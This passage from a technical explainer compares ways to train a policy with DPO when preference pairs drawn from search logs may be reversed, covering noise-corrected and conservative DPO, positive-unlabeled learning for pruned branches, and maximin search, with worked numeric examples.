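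$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{corr}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(w,l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

This loss, averaged over random reversals at rate $\varepsilon$, equals the loss on clean data. Each pair gets more weight than in plain DPO, so a reversed pair does more damage, but the correct pairs outweigh it on average.

In one experiment, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews and randomly reversed 40% of the preference pairs. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.99 with the noise-corrected loss, the same as for plain DPO on clean data. On the noisy data, plain DPO reached 0.88 and conservative DPO reached 0.83. Conservative DPO makes the policy more cautious but doesn't undo the bias from the reversed pairs.

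These results depend on the reversals being random. In the earlier example of systematic errors, 5% of the pairs for a familiar method were reversed and 80% of those for an unfamiliar one, or 20% overall. A developer who knew only the average would set $\varepsilon = 0.2$. The push at the start of training, compared with clean data, would be:

| | Plain DPO | Conservative DPO | Noise-corrected DPO |
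|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar method | 90% | 54% | 150% |
| Unfamiliar method | 60%, wrong direction | 36%, wrong direction | 100%, wrong direction |
| All pairs | 60% | 36% | 100% |

The correction restores the average exactly, but for the unfamiliar method it brings a weakened push in the wrong direction to full strength. Conservative DPO reduces the damage only by learning less from every pair. No value of $\varepsilon$ below one half can fix the direction for one group, because both formulas multiply the push for all pairs by the same positive number.

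Separate rates for the two methods would solve this, but a developer would have to know both rates. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning the rate by cross-validation, but held-out pairs from a search log would have the same systematic errors as the training pairs.

Some newer methods, including that of Xu and colleagues, estimate how likely each pair is to be reversed. *PLC-DPO* (2026) reports a test in which researchers reversed 20% of the pairs. The method gave a randomly chosen reversed pair a higher estimate than a randomly chosen unchanged pair about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Such estimates are useful for finding scattered mistakes. Errors that always go the same way are harder to find, because the wrong pairs agree with one another and the correct ones are the exceptions.

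*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares random reversals with a harder setting in which reversals depend on a pair's features. In the harder setting, no method recovered the direction of the true preferences when 40% of the pairs were reversed. The paper's own method had the lowest errors overall in that setting, but its constants were tuned on clean validation data. For a search log, clean data would mean pairs with known outcomes, and the outcomes of pruned branches are unknown.

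A developer can still use conservative DPO without estimating any rates, by setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.5 for every pair whose dispreferred step was never followed. Such a pair does not change the policy at the start of training. If other updates later make the policy favor one step more than the reference model did, the pair moves the odds back toward the reference model's. This protects the division shortcut from side effects of training on other pairs, but it also protects real mistakes.

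### Treating pruned branches as unlabeled

*Positive-unlabeled learning* methods handle data with some confirmed positive cases and many unlabeled ones. In a search log, the branches that reached the right answer are positive, and the pruned branches, which include both good and bad ones, are unlabeled. These methods are most useful for retraining an evaluator, because they estimate the chance that a branch is good rather than which of two branches is better.

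The simplest version trains a model to predict which branches are confirmed successes, then corrects its predictions. It assumes that every good branch has the same chance $c$ of being followed to its answer, whatever kind of branch it is. For branches with the record $x$, this gives

$$P(\text{confirmed success} \mid x) = c \times P(\text{good} \mid x),$$

so dividing the prediction by $c$ gives the chance that the branch is good. The evaluator may reject bad branches as often as it likes. Only its treatment of good branches has to be even.

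An evaluator with a bias against a method breaks this assumption. In the earlier example, the search followed 80% of ordinary openings but only 10% of division openings, and a model that counted pruned branches as failures learned values of 48% and 9%. Dividing both by $c = 0.8$ gives 60% for ordinary openings, which is right if the followed openings were typical, but only 11% for division, which succeeded 90% of the time when followed. Changing $c$ doesn't help, because it doesn't change the ratio between the two values.

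The assumption is more plausible if good branches were dropped for reasons unrelated to their method, such as a full beam or a server crash. The developer also needs a value for $c$, and getting one from the log requires a further assumption, such as that some recognizable group of branches is always good. None of the methods for training on search trees described so far treats pruned branches this way. Most of them also have data on which followed branches failed, which the simplest version of this approach doesn't use.

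### Pruning more cautiously

The developer can also change the next search so that it drops fewer good branches. In the maximin search of Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, the evaluator's scores are uncertain, and similar branches are likely to have similar errors. If a process reward model overrates one line of reasoning, an ordinary beam may fill up with near-copies of it. Maximin search instead chooses the set $S$ of $m$ branches that maximizes

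$$\sum_{i \in S} s_i \;-\; B\sqrt{\sum_{i \in S}\sum_{j \in S} K_{ij}}.$$

The score of branch $i$ is $s_i$, and $K_{ij}$ measures the similarity of branches $i$ and $j$, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical. The search calculates $K_{ij}$ from the reward model's internal representation of each branch. Joo and Klabjan prove that the second term is the largest total error the chosen scores could contain if errors vary smoothly between similar branches and the constant $B$ limits their size. The method therefore picks the set with the best worst case.

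Suppose a search has two places and $B = 1$. The step "48 × 20 = 960" scores 0.9, and "20 × 48 = 960", practically the same step, scores 0.8. Together they get 1.7 − √4 = −0.3. If the division step is completely different from the first, the penalty for that pair is only √2, or about 1.41. Division then takes the second place if it scores above about 0.21, so its original score of 2 out of 10 would narrowly miss. In an ordinary search, it would need more than 0.8.

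Joo and Klabjan tested two small models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3.5-mini, in searches that kept up to 16 or 64 branches. They report average improvements of 17% to 35% over ordinary search with the same reward model. Averages calculated from the accuracies in their results table are smaller, from about 3% to 28% depending on the model and the search size. Most of the improvement comes from two AIME competition sets with 30 problems each, where one or two more correct answers can be a large relative gain. Accuracy rose by 0.6 to 4.4 points on MATH-500 and changed by −0.2 to 1.8 points on GSM8K. With 16 branches, running time increased by only 0.27%, so even a small gain may be worthwhile.

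Another test added random noise to the reward model's scores on 100 MATH-500 problems. At a moderate noise level, ordinary search lost 12.7% of its accuracy, and maximin search lost 1.4%. The noise was independent for each branch, so the test doesn't show how well maximin search works when the evaluator marks down every division step. The penalty makes near-copies less attractive, but it doesn't raise the score of an underrated method.

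These experiments measured answers but did not examine training. Following a more varied set of branches should give the developer outcomes for more kinds of reasoning, but the developer would still have to decide how to label the many branches without outcomes.

### Choosing an option

If many pairs in an old dataset have finished solutions on both sides, the safest choice is to keep only those pairs. If there are few such pairs but the developer knows how often the policy solved each problem without pruning, neutral values let the developer train on the followed steps without penalizing the rest. Noise-corrected DPO suits pairs with scattered errors at a known rate, such as slips by human raters, but is a poor choice when an evaluator may be biased against a whole method. Positive-unlabeled learning is worth trying when the search lacked room for all the good branches and dropped some roughly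 at random.

When there is no answer key, as in coaching, dropping every pair without an outcome would leave nothing to train on. Conservative DPO at least limits how strongly the policy learns the evaluator's preferences, although it doesn't identify which of them are wrong. A developer about to run a new search can combine cautious pruning with any of these options. If they also save the branches and the policy, they can still do an audit later.
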